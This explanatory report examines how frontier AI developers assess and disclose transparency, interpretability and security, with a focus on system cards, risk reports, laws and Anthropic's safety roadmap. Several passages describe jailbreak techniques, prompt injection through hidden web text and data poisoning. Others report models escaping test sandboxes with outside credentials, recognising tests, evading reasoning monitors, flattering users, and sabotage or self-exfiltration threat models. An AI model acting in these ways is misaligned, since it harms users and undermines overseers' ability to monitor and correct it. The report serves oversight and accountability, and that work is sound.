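# How frontier AI developers assess progress on transparency, interpretability and security against attacks

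## What transparency, interpretability and security mean here

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They say they are becoming more open about their models, better at understanding how the models work and better at resisting attackers. Transparency is how much a developer discloses about its models and practices. Interpretability is a set of methods for explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Security against attacks is the ability of a model, and of the company that holds it, to withstand attempts to misuse, steal or corrupt the model.

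The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms differently. It uses "institutional transparency" for what an organisation discloses and "algorithmic transparency" for how well people can know the factors behind a model's output, including its inner workings. Algorithmic transparency overlaps with interpretability, so transparency here means disclosure alone. The report also separates a system's security (resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks) from its robustness, which includes resisting users who try to make it act harmfully, but security here covers both.

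### One example of each goal

What a developer publishes about its training data is the standard test of its disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to name the five main sources for each way they acquire data: public material, licensed material, records of customers' use, text written by paid workers, and text generated by other models. A developer that publishes these lists becomes more transparent, even if no one understands what its model learned from the data.

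Interpretability researchers study the computation inside a model. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and the chatbot refuses. If asked why, it may give an explanation that doesn't match the computation behind the refusal. A researcher can instead record the model's internal activity while it processes the request and search for a feature, which is a pattern in that activity that researchers link to a concept, such as "dangerous request". The pattern might only track the word "pathogen", so she tests whether changing it affects the model's behavior. If the model stops refusing when she suppresses the feature, and refuses a harmless question when she strengthens it, she has evidence that the feature helps cause refusals.

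The security example involves an AI agent, a model that can use tools and take actions. A user asks the agent to compare hotels, and one of the web pages it opens contains a line of invisible text telling it to forward the user's emails to a stranger. A secure agent ignores that line and carries on comparing hotels. This is hard because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST. The model gets one long run of text, and nothing in its form reliably distinguishes the user's request from the contents of the web page. The guide compares this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

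Success on one of these goals does not guarantee success on another. A full list of training sources does not show why a model refused a particular request, and a filter can catch the hidden instruction even if nobody understands the model behind it. Disclosure can also weaken security. Vassilev and colleagues include limits on releasing public information among the measures that may make attacks harder.

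Open-weight models show the split between transparency, interpretability and security most clearly. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Some developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, let anyone download their weights, which gives interpretability researchers direct access to the model's internals but ends the developer's control. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim supplement to the International AI Safety Report, discusses "unlearning", a family of techniques meant to make models resist harmful modification. Researchers have reversed it with further training on fewer than 100 examples. Developers that release weights are not necessarily open about everything else. Wan and colleagues gave those three companies an average of only 30 points out of 100 for transparency.

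Some experimental evidence points to a trade-off between these goals within a single model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2024 study in which Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained image classifiers on four sets of facial data. They used differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that nobody can pick out an individual's data. Privacy improved on all four sets, but explainability got worse and accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points in some configurations. Face classifiers are very different from frontier language models, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that the goals advance together.

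### What a deployed model consists of

The core of an AI product is the model's weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. By themselves, the weights only turn an input into an output. The developer builds the product around them by adding a chat window or programming interface, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's input), and often tools such as web search or email. Many current models also produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of that reasoning can predict or detect a property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating on a task.

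Some safeguards are in the model's weights and others are outside them. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They may then add classifiers, which are separate programs (often smaller AI models) that screen text for forbidden content. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's output before it is sent. Other monitors can check the model's chain of thought or internal activity, and staff can review logs and ban accounts.

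Bengio and colleagues call this layering defence-in-depth. If an attack gets past the model's own training one time in ten and past the classifier one time in ten, and the two failures are independent, it gets past both one time in a hundred. But the failures may not be independent. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detection systems may fail in the same cases as the models they monitor. For example, a request in an obscure cipher could get past both, and then the second layer adds little protection.

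Interpreting a test result requires knowing what was tested, because "the model" may mean the bare weights or the whole product. Finding that the bare model gives dangerous help does not show that a customer could get that help through the product. A product may also pass every test because of a classifier, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without it.

### Three targets of attack

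Outsiders can go after a model's behaviour, its weights or its training data.

Attacks on behaviour come in two main forms. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its developer wants it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe many techniques: asking the model to play a character without scruples, telling it to begin its answer with "Sure", encoding the request, or translating it into a language that safety training barely covered. A universal jailbreak works across many requests, so an attacker who finds one can keep reusing it. In a prompt injection the attacker is usually a third party, who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. The user is then the victim. (NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and also applies "prompt injection" to some attacks by users themselves, so figures from different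 sources do not always count the same thing.)

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker gets the result they want. It means little without the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 7%, the chance of at least one success is about half with ten attempts, and success is almost certain with a hundred. Bengio and colleagues also give a success rate of roughly half within ten attempts for prompt injection, based on figures that developers reported for models released up to 2025.

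Real attempts are not independent, so estimates that assume independence can be too high or too low. Some scenarios may resist every attempt, in which case the cumulative success rate levels off. But a capable attacker learns from each failure. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the defence instead of using a fixed list. A defence that blocks every attack on a published list may fail against the first person who studies it. Red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, can use adaptive attacks or a fixed list.

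Stealing a model's weights is a different kind of attack, closer to ordinary computer intrusion or insider theft. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, logs or account bans, and can try to train away its remaining refusals. Model extraction is a slower method, in which an attacker sends specially built queries and uses the answers to infer information about the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues, who recovered one layer of the weights of commercial language models in this way. That layer is only a small part of the model, but the companies had not intended to reveal it.

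Attackers can insert malicious material into a model's training data, which is called data poisoning, or extract training data from the model. Developers collect much of their data from the web, and an attacker may be able to buy a domain that a published dataset points to and replace its contents. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to make specific prompts trigger unwanted behaviour. In a case of extraction, researchers recovered further fragments of a copyrighted *New York Times* article by giving a language model a single sentence from it and feeding the model's continuations back to it.

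Different attacks need different defences. A locked-down data centre doesn't protect against a malicious web page, nor does a classifier on the chat window protect against an employee with a copy of the weights. But an attack on one target can make another vulnerable. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoned data can plant a trigger phrase that later works as a universal jailbreak.

### Who does the measuring

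Developers produce most of the evidence about themselves. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which protections. A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues how much risk its models pose, given their capabilities and safeguards.

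Several kinds of outsider check or grade that work. Governments have set up specialist institutes to test advanced models and do safety research. Stanford HAI lists fully operational ones in Britain (the AI Security Institute), the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel. METR is a non-profit that evaluates what models can do on their own and what risks follow. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, partly through public contests. Other groups publish scores, often without testing any models. Some are academic, like Wan and colleagues, most of whom work at American universities. Others are advocacy groups, like the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on safety.

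### Three questions to ask of any measurement

It matters who ran an assessment, because a developer knows its own model best but also chooses which results to publish. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their main models but often give too little detail for others to repeat them, and that only some companies let third parties test a model before release. Outside evaluators have less reason to favor the developer, though they may depend on it for access, money or permission to publish.

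The results of a security test depend on how much access and time the testers had, and whether the safeguards were on. In black-box testing, testers can only send queries and read the answers, while in white-box testing they have full knowledge of the system, including its weights. Many arrangements fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current tests may understate the weaknesses open to attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck", and that any test describes the system at one moment. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but even a hundred failed attacks prove only that those testers, with that access, did not find one.

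*Does it measure an outcome, an activity or a statement?* For prompt injection, "We train our models to resist it" is a statement, five hundred hours of red-teaming is an activity, and the share of attacks that got through, given with the number of attempts, is an outcome. Statements are the easiest to count, so they appear in many claims of progress. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, which is a fact about documents. They also cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

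Transparency is a partial exception because disclosure is itself the desired result. But a transparency score measures only what a company discloses. A company can earn points by fully describing a poor practice, and the points do not show that the description is true.

An outcome holds only for the conditions of its test. Stanford HAI reports that most models rated "good" or "very good" in ordinary use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. When the testers tried jailbreaks on the same models, nearly every score fell, some by a full grade or more.

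## What developers publish about their models

The system card is the main public record of what a developer tested before a release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published new ones in autumn 2026. These cards contain a lot of unflattering information about the models, but much less about how the companies made them.

### What the autumn 2026 documents cover

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and organisations generally have to apply for access. One system card covers both, so readers need to know which version each test used. Tests on Mythos show what the model can do, while tests on Fable show how it behaves for customers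 with Fable's safeguards in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, identifies the version tested throughout.

The June card has little on training. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It explains how its web crawler treats sites whose owners don't want them crawled, but it names no datasets and gives no quantities. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the release, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews each major system card at length, found no meaningful changes in the training section of the November card.

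Google DeepMind publishes full evaluation results in safety reports and summaries in model cards. For Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced on 30 September, the model card has 14 pages and the safety report 217, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. The card describes the training data in the usual general terms, and the longer report does not add detail. Google has been vague about training data before. When asked for the index by Wan and colleagues how it acquires data, it said that it used "most of these industry methods", and then listed kinds of data such as web documents, code and images. The assessors gave the answer zero because Google had listed kinds of data without saying how it got them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

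In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, its September flagship, OpenAI reports that the model's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that when outside customers use Astra, it now monitors all of the model's tool use for signs of misaligned behaviour, which takes significant computing power. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's summary of the card. Astra's lower monitorability makes this drop harder to interpret. If the monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the drop could be due to misbehaviour that they no longer catch.

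The table below compares Anthropic's documents with Google's. Its sources are the June card, Mowshowitz's reviews, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, and the contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Topic | Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5 to 5.2 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Types of source; no named datasets or amounts | Types of source |
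| Compute and design | Parameter count and architecture absent | Chips and software used for training |
| Internals | Interpretability as evidence that the model knows when an action is transgressive | Probes of internal activity among the live safeguards |
| Written reasoning | Denser and harder to interpret than in earlier models (June) | Readable by default, but the model can often evade a monitor when motivated |
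| Prompt injection | Best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark (June) | Attacks resisted "in most test scenarios" |
| Jailbreaks | In-house and outside red-teaming of cyber safeguards (June) | Tests of severity and robustness for cyber, chemical and biological misuse |
| Theft of weights | Admission that a determined state might succeed (June); controls in the risk report | No heading of its own among the mitigations |
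| Outside testing | UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR (November) | Separate sections for cyber, weapons and manipulation |

xAI and Meta publish the same kinds of document. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, measures behaviour under two headings, malicious use and loss of control, which the company had already used to sort risks in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). It then tests for dangerous capabilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Meta wrote a dedicated Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark.

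The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published almost the opposite of what Anthropic does. Its technical report on the V3 model, from December 2024, gave the parameter count (671 billion), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments) and the computing time (about 2.8 million GPU-hours), but had no section on dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek couldn't have kept the parameter count secret because it released the model's weights, but it chose to publish the other two figures.

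### From test results to a verdict

Readers may be unable to check the conclusions of even a long card. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi examined eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and proposed that an outsider should be able to trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigation and the risk that remains. If a step is missing, even a candid document gives readers only a summary of the company's judgement.

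The June card comes close to that standard on biological weapons. A model crosses Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does not cross this threshold because it is weak at open-ended ideation and at recovering from critical errors. But it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It therefore added classifiers to Fable 5 that pass advanced biology requests to an older model. It said a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could still have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights.

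Outsiders can see that the scores are rising but can't tell how close they are to the level that would change Anthropic's verdict. In an exercise for the November card, expert teams worked on two research problems with Mythos 5.2. Thirteen of the 16 participants on one problem and 14 of 16 on the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. No submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

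Companies can partly avoid this problem by adding protections before they are sure that a model needs them. Google reported that it could not rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching its first critical thresholds for cyberattacks and biological information, and added new mitigations. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having passed a lower biological threshold, CB-1, for a similar reason. This caution is sensible, but it shifts the burden of proof to showing that the safeguards work. Anthropic says that it may analyse a threshold in less detail once it has the matching protections.

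Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Anthropic's card also reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The 3.1% figure could be low partly because Mythos 5.2 suspected a test, which would make it weaker evidence that the model would stay inside a sandbox in real use.

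The choice of comparison matters too. Mowshowitz found that the Gemini 4 safety report compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. He thought the clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. He also complained that he had no way to judge what some scores meant. Even if each number is correct, readers need the same comparison every time to tell whether Google's models are improving.

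### How a risk report differs from a system card

Anthropic publishes system cards for individual models and risk reports for the company as a whole. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under version 3 of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It assesses all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its own staff use, and the safeguards around them. Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months. In between, each system card explains how the new model changes the last assessment. The policy requires such an analysis whenever a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed.

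The February report rates the risk in two ways. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company's marginal risk could be low merely because its competitors are careless, so absolute risk is the harder test. Anthropic rates the risk as very low for automated research, "very low but not negligible" for both sabotage and known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and low "but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons.

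Its case on sabotage shows how a claim-by-claim argument works. Sabotage here means that a model misuses its access inside an organisation, for example by altering the results of safety research, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model and the one its staff used most. Four claims about the model come first:

1. There was little reason to expect dangerous goals, given experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty researchers have in producing coherently or subtly misaligned models on purpose.
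2. Tests before release found no dangerous coherent goals, and only limited misalignment that depends on context.
3. The model could not have undermined those tests. The support includes its unreliability on complex tasks, measurements of its skill at sabotage and at hiding messages in text, exercises with deliberately misaligned models, and exploratory interpretability work.
4. The model has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and limited ability to carry out long software tasks.

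The report then describes Anthropic's monitoring and security, and examines eight ways the model could cause harm, including planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models, and copying its own weights out of the company.

This layout lets a critic challenge one claim and see which others depend on it. If a model can recognise a test and behave well because of it, the clean results in claim 2 lose most of their value, so the argument depends heavily on claim 3. Claims 3 and 4 both depend on things the model can't do, so greater capability weakens them even if the model's goals stay the same, and developers need to renew the argument regularly.

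Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The card cited Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report for the reason, which was greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Developers can use a risk report to account for that kind of evidence even when a new model's test scores look fine.

By November the argument had eight numbered claims. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2's greater capabilities had weakened two of them, but that the argument's conclusions had more support than they needed and still held. It left five other claims unchanged. Mowshowitz likes this method of reporting only what has changed, but worries that it favours old arguments. If each model weakens the case slightly and each change looks too small to matter, the company could keep relying on an argument that it would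 reject if it started afresh.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, extra requirements apply if the company observes or expects AI to speed up its research progress by a certain amount. In the November card, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe internal use of the model was doubling the pace of its AI research. Mowshowitz reports that the company updated its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public in the United States, the day after the release. The updated filing stated that Anthropic had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, since the card was about the present and the filing about the future, but someone who had read only the card would not have known that Anthropic considered the threshold met. Mowshowitz thinks current models had already met it. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding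 up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, although that figure was for a more advanced internal model.

### Late, thin and missing documents

For years developers published these documents voluntarily, and in 2025 several fell short. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. The company told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it "meager", according to a later Fortune article. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model.

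Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Dataconomy reported that Bankston called the trend of sporadic and vague reports a "race to the bottom".

Coverage has improved since then. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, now lists separate cards for many smaller releases, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI published an account of its safety preparations and promised that the system card would include the test details on release.

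Outsiders still can't easily check whether a document came out on time. Google's index gives only the date of the latest version. The entry for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October, but Google began giving the model to selected cybersecurity defenders on 30 September, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. The index date doesn't show whether those first users had a card to read. Anthropic's June card is easier to check because it opens with a changelog, which shows that two days after publication the company corrected several figures and rewrote its description of a safeguard it had since changed.

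### What the law requires

Laws now make some of these promises mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of general-purpose models and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the EU duties. In 2025 Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

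| Law or code | Public | Regulators only | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | Summaries of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
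| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports | Within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation on request, including design, compute and energy use | Serious incidents with systemic-risk models, "without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full framework and a report on each systemic-risk model | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

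SB 53 addresses the disputes of 2025 fairly directly. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a model, so it is no longer enough to say that the report is forthcoming. The computing threshold also gives companies less discretion over which models count as frontier models. But the law's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to others mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company that starts with a small group of early testers may be able to publish later.

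The EU asks for more information on training data than developers usually put in a card. The Commission's template for the public summary asks developers to list their main data collections. It also asks large companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. The EU's AI Office can demand the compute and design details that Anthropic leaves out of its cards, but the public has no right to see them.

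The incident rules differ in what must be reported as well as in their deadlines. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without any injury, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Code of Practice treats the copying of weights out of a company as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due within five days. A theft that injures no one could therefore be reportable under the Code but not under SB 53. The public might not hear of it in either case, since California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

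### Redaction and the reasons for secrecy

SB 53 lets developers redact the required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed, justify removing it, and keep the full text for five years.

Those rules may not cover everything a developer publishes. The table of contents of Anthropic's February Risk Report lists an appendix titled only "[Appendix redacted]", between one on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Anthropic wrote that the report may serve some regulatory requirements but was not designed to satisfy them all, and that it addresses the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A company that publishes more than the law requires may have more freedom to redact the extra material.

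Developers often have both commercial and safety reasons for secrecy. Google lists the layers of protection around Argon, including classifiers, pattern-matching rules, probes of internal activity and monitors that read the chain of thought, but gives few details. Mowshowitz attributes this to trade secrets, though the details would also help someone trying to get past the filters. Anthropic has both kinds of reason to protect its models' written reasoning. It says that others illicitly train models on Claude's outputs on an industrial scale, and that this practice, called distillation, can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Help Net Security describes a feature that stops users from editing Claude's earlier context to extract its reasoning. The feature protects Anthropic's business and may prevent some misuse, but it also makes outside researchers rely more on the company's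 account of what the reasoning contains.

These reasons are much weaker for some omissions that critics complain about. A company could say which score on a biology exercise would trigger its next threshold without revealing the questions or the design of a filter. It could also compare a new model with the same predecessor throughout a report. Neither change would help an attacker much.

When details are too dangerous to publish, a developer can disclose them confidentially. The EU's model reports work this way, and Google described something similar in its launch post for Argon. According to The Indian Express, the post said Google was taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release. Officials can then examine the material, but everyone else has to trust that they have the time and expertise to do it well.

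## Safety goals with dates, and how developers grade themselves

System cards and risk reports describe models and safeguards as they are. A developer can also announce in advance what it means to achieve, by when, and how it will judge the result, so that outsiders can later compare the outcome with the plan. Anthropic has done this since February 2026 in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. (Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developer intends and not to cause harm on its own initiative.)

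Version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework requires the roadmap. The goals are "not hard commitments", according to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), but the company promises to grade its progress publicly. It can change the goals, though it says it will try not to make them less ambitious just because it can't meet them. Each goal has a target date and a description of success, and many come with a statement of how confident Anthropic is. When the company completes or changes a goal, it logs the change and moves the old wording to an archive, *Previous goals* (2026), so readers can check a grade against the original goal.

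### The goals and their status

The table shows where the goals stood after the update of 19 October 2026. Eight goals date from February. The two marked "follow-on" replaced the first goal in April, and the last two were added in October.

| Goal | First target date | Test of success | Later changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch "moonshot" security research | 1 April 2026 | Choose and begin one to three projects, with further goals for each | Two follow-on goals | Met |
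| Follow-on: mock high-security environment, phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | Inventory of components; preliminary costs and timelines | Date moved to 30 September | Met "broadly" |
| Follow-on: provable inference | 30 September 2026 | Prototype that ties a model's outputs to one set of weights | Renamed "inference verification" | Met "broadly" |
| Principles for data retention | 1 April 2026 | Internal report, then a new goal or an announcement that there will be none | No new goal | Met |
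| Roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Publish ambitious policy proposals | Two new policy goals | Met, in Anthropic's view |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Keep the public text current; check training data; assess alignment, with interpretability | Publication deadline reworded in July | Retired |
| World-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Report on whether in-house jailbreak findings outdo those of the bug bounty | None | Met early |
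| Fully automated attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | System that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement | None | Open |
| "Eyes on everything" | 1 January 2027 | Central records of critical development work, with AI analysis | None | Open |
| Levelling up security | 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of listed improvements | Data-centre and platform security added | Open |
| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Publish it | New | Open |
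| Framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Publish a proposal, or explain why not | New | Open |

Anthropic met four of the eight original goals on the tests it had set, but some tests were much harder than others. The red-teaming goal was the hardest because staff had to find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses. Anthropic reported success almost three months early, after an automated system matched or beat the best human entry in every comparison. The company could have failed this test, since it had to match outsiders' performance. But it chose the comparison, ran it and judged the result itself. In October it published only a summary, with a fuller account planned.

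The data-retention goal, which concerned how long Anthropic keeps records of customers' use, was much easier to meet. It required an internal report, followed by either a new public goal or an announcement that there would be none. Anthropic finished the report three days early and later announced that it would not set one. Similarly, Anthropic could meet the new goal on the pace of AI development by explaining why it decided against a proposal, so it can miss goals like these only by staying silent or running late.

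Anthropic counts its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, toward its policy goal. The framework proposes that frontier developers test for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency with power to act. Anyone can confirm that the document exists, but it is a matter of opinion whether it is ambitious, as the goal required.

The word "broadly" reflects some unfinished work. The mock environment was meant to show how Anthropic's research would run under extreme security, including matching physical controls. In October the company wrote that it had built prototypes and an inventory but had not focused on the physical controls. The archive lists both follow-on goals as "Completed" and gives the full explanation further down, so a reader who looked only at the status line would miss the qualification.

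Anthropic moved one date, for the first phase of the mock environment. It announced the change ten days before the deadline, saying it wanted the same staff to work on improving its security more generally. An outsider can't tell whether the goal lost priority or was already running late, though moving the date may well have been the right choice. Anthropic is at least careful with the record. The May version of the roadmap gave two different dates for this goal, and the company logged the correction in July.

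### The retired alignment goal

Claude's Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution" was a group of measures for checking that the models' training and behaviour match that document. It was due on 1 October. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October without marking it met or missed, and reported on each part.

Anthropic says it kept the public Constitution up to date, but it had reworded this requirement in July. It originally had 90 days from a relevant internal update to publish the new text. Now the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on that text, inside or outside the company. If staff revised the Constitution in January and first deployed a model trained on it in June, the public version would be due in September instead of April. Anthropic called this a clarification. There is a reasonable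 case for matching the public text to the models in use, but the new wording also gives the company more time.

Anthropic had also planned to check a representative sample of its post-training data, the material that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. It ran this check at first, then stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat flagged nothing either. The data may be clean, or the check may be bad at spotting violations. Anthropic could find out by planting known violations and counting how many the check catches, but it does not mention doing this in its update.

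The interpretability part of the goal had the most specific wording. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to give its alignment assessments "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It was moderately confident that it would achieve this, but warned that interpretability work on a new model might take longer than the time available before release.

In its October update, Anthropic writes that interpretability has become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards include evidence from it. But the goal as worded requires interpretability to reveal a problem that behavioural tests missed, or to change how people understand one that they found, and such evidence could appear in every card without doing either. Anthropic's cards do contain something of the second kind, namely evidence that a model internally registers when an action is transgressive, which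 would be hard to establish from a transcript. Anthropic could therefore fairly argue that it met this part of the goal, but it doesn't do so in the update.

Anthropic is more direct about a shortfall in red-teaming. It had intended to attack its own alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by training deliberately misaligned models ("model organisms") and testing whether its assessment could catch them. It did some of this and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended". Oddly, red-teaming was one of the parts of the goal in which the company had expressed high confidence, although it had noted that its exercises so far were limited.

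The shortfall in red-teaming also weakens the argument in Anthropic's August risk report that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. That argument relies partly on the company's alignment assessment, and the most direct way to learn how much the assessment misses is to plant problems and see whether it finds them.

Anthropic now has no dated goal for alignment, although its policy calls for concrete plans in that area. It says it is considering which goals would be most effective and will publish more. It is also setting up a regular process for publishing, outside system cards, what it learns about its models' alignment, with criteria for what to report and when.

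### The aim for interpretability by 2027

Anthropic had earlier set a much harder target for interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would become an "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

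An invented example shows how far Amodei's aim is from the roadmap's goal. Suppose researchers plant 100 different problems in test models. Behavioural testing finds 70 of them, and interpretability finds 40, including 5 that behavioural testing missed. Those 5 are a meaningful extra signal, so the roadmap's goal is met. But interpretability missed 60 of the 100 problems, so it falls well short of Amodei's aim. A real test would also have to count false alarms, and it couldn't cover kinds of problem that nobody had thought to plant.

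Amodei described one small exercise of this sort. A team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The tools can evidently help, but one exercise isn't enough to tell how often they would find a problem.

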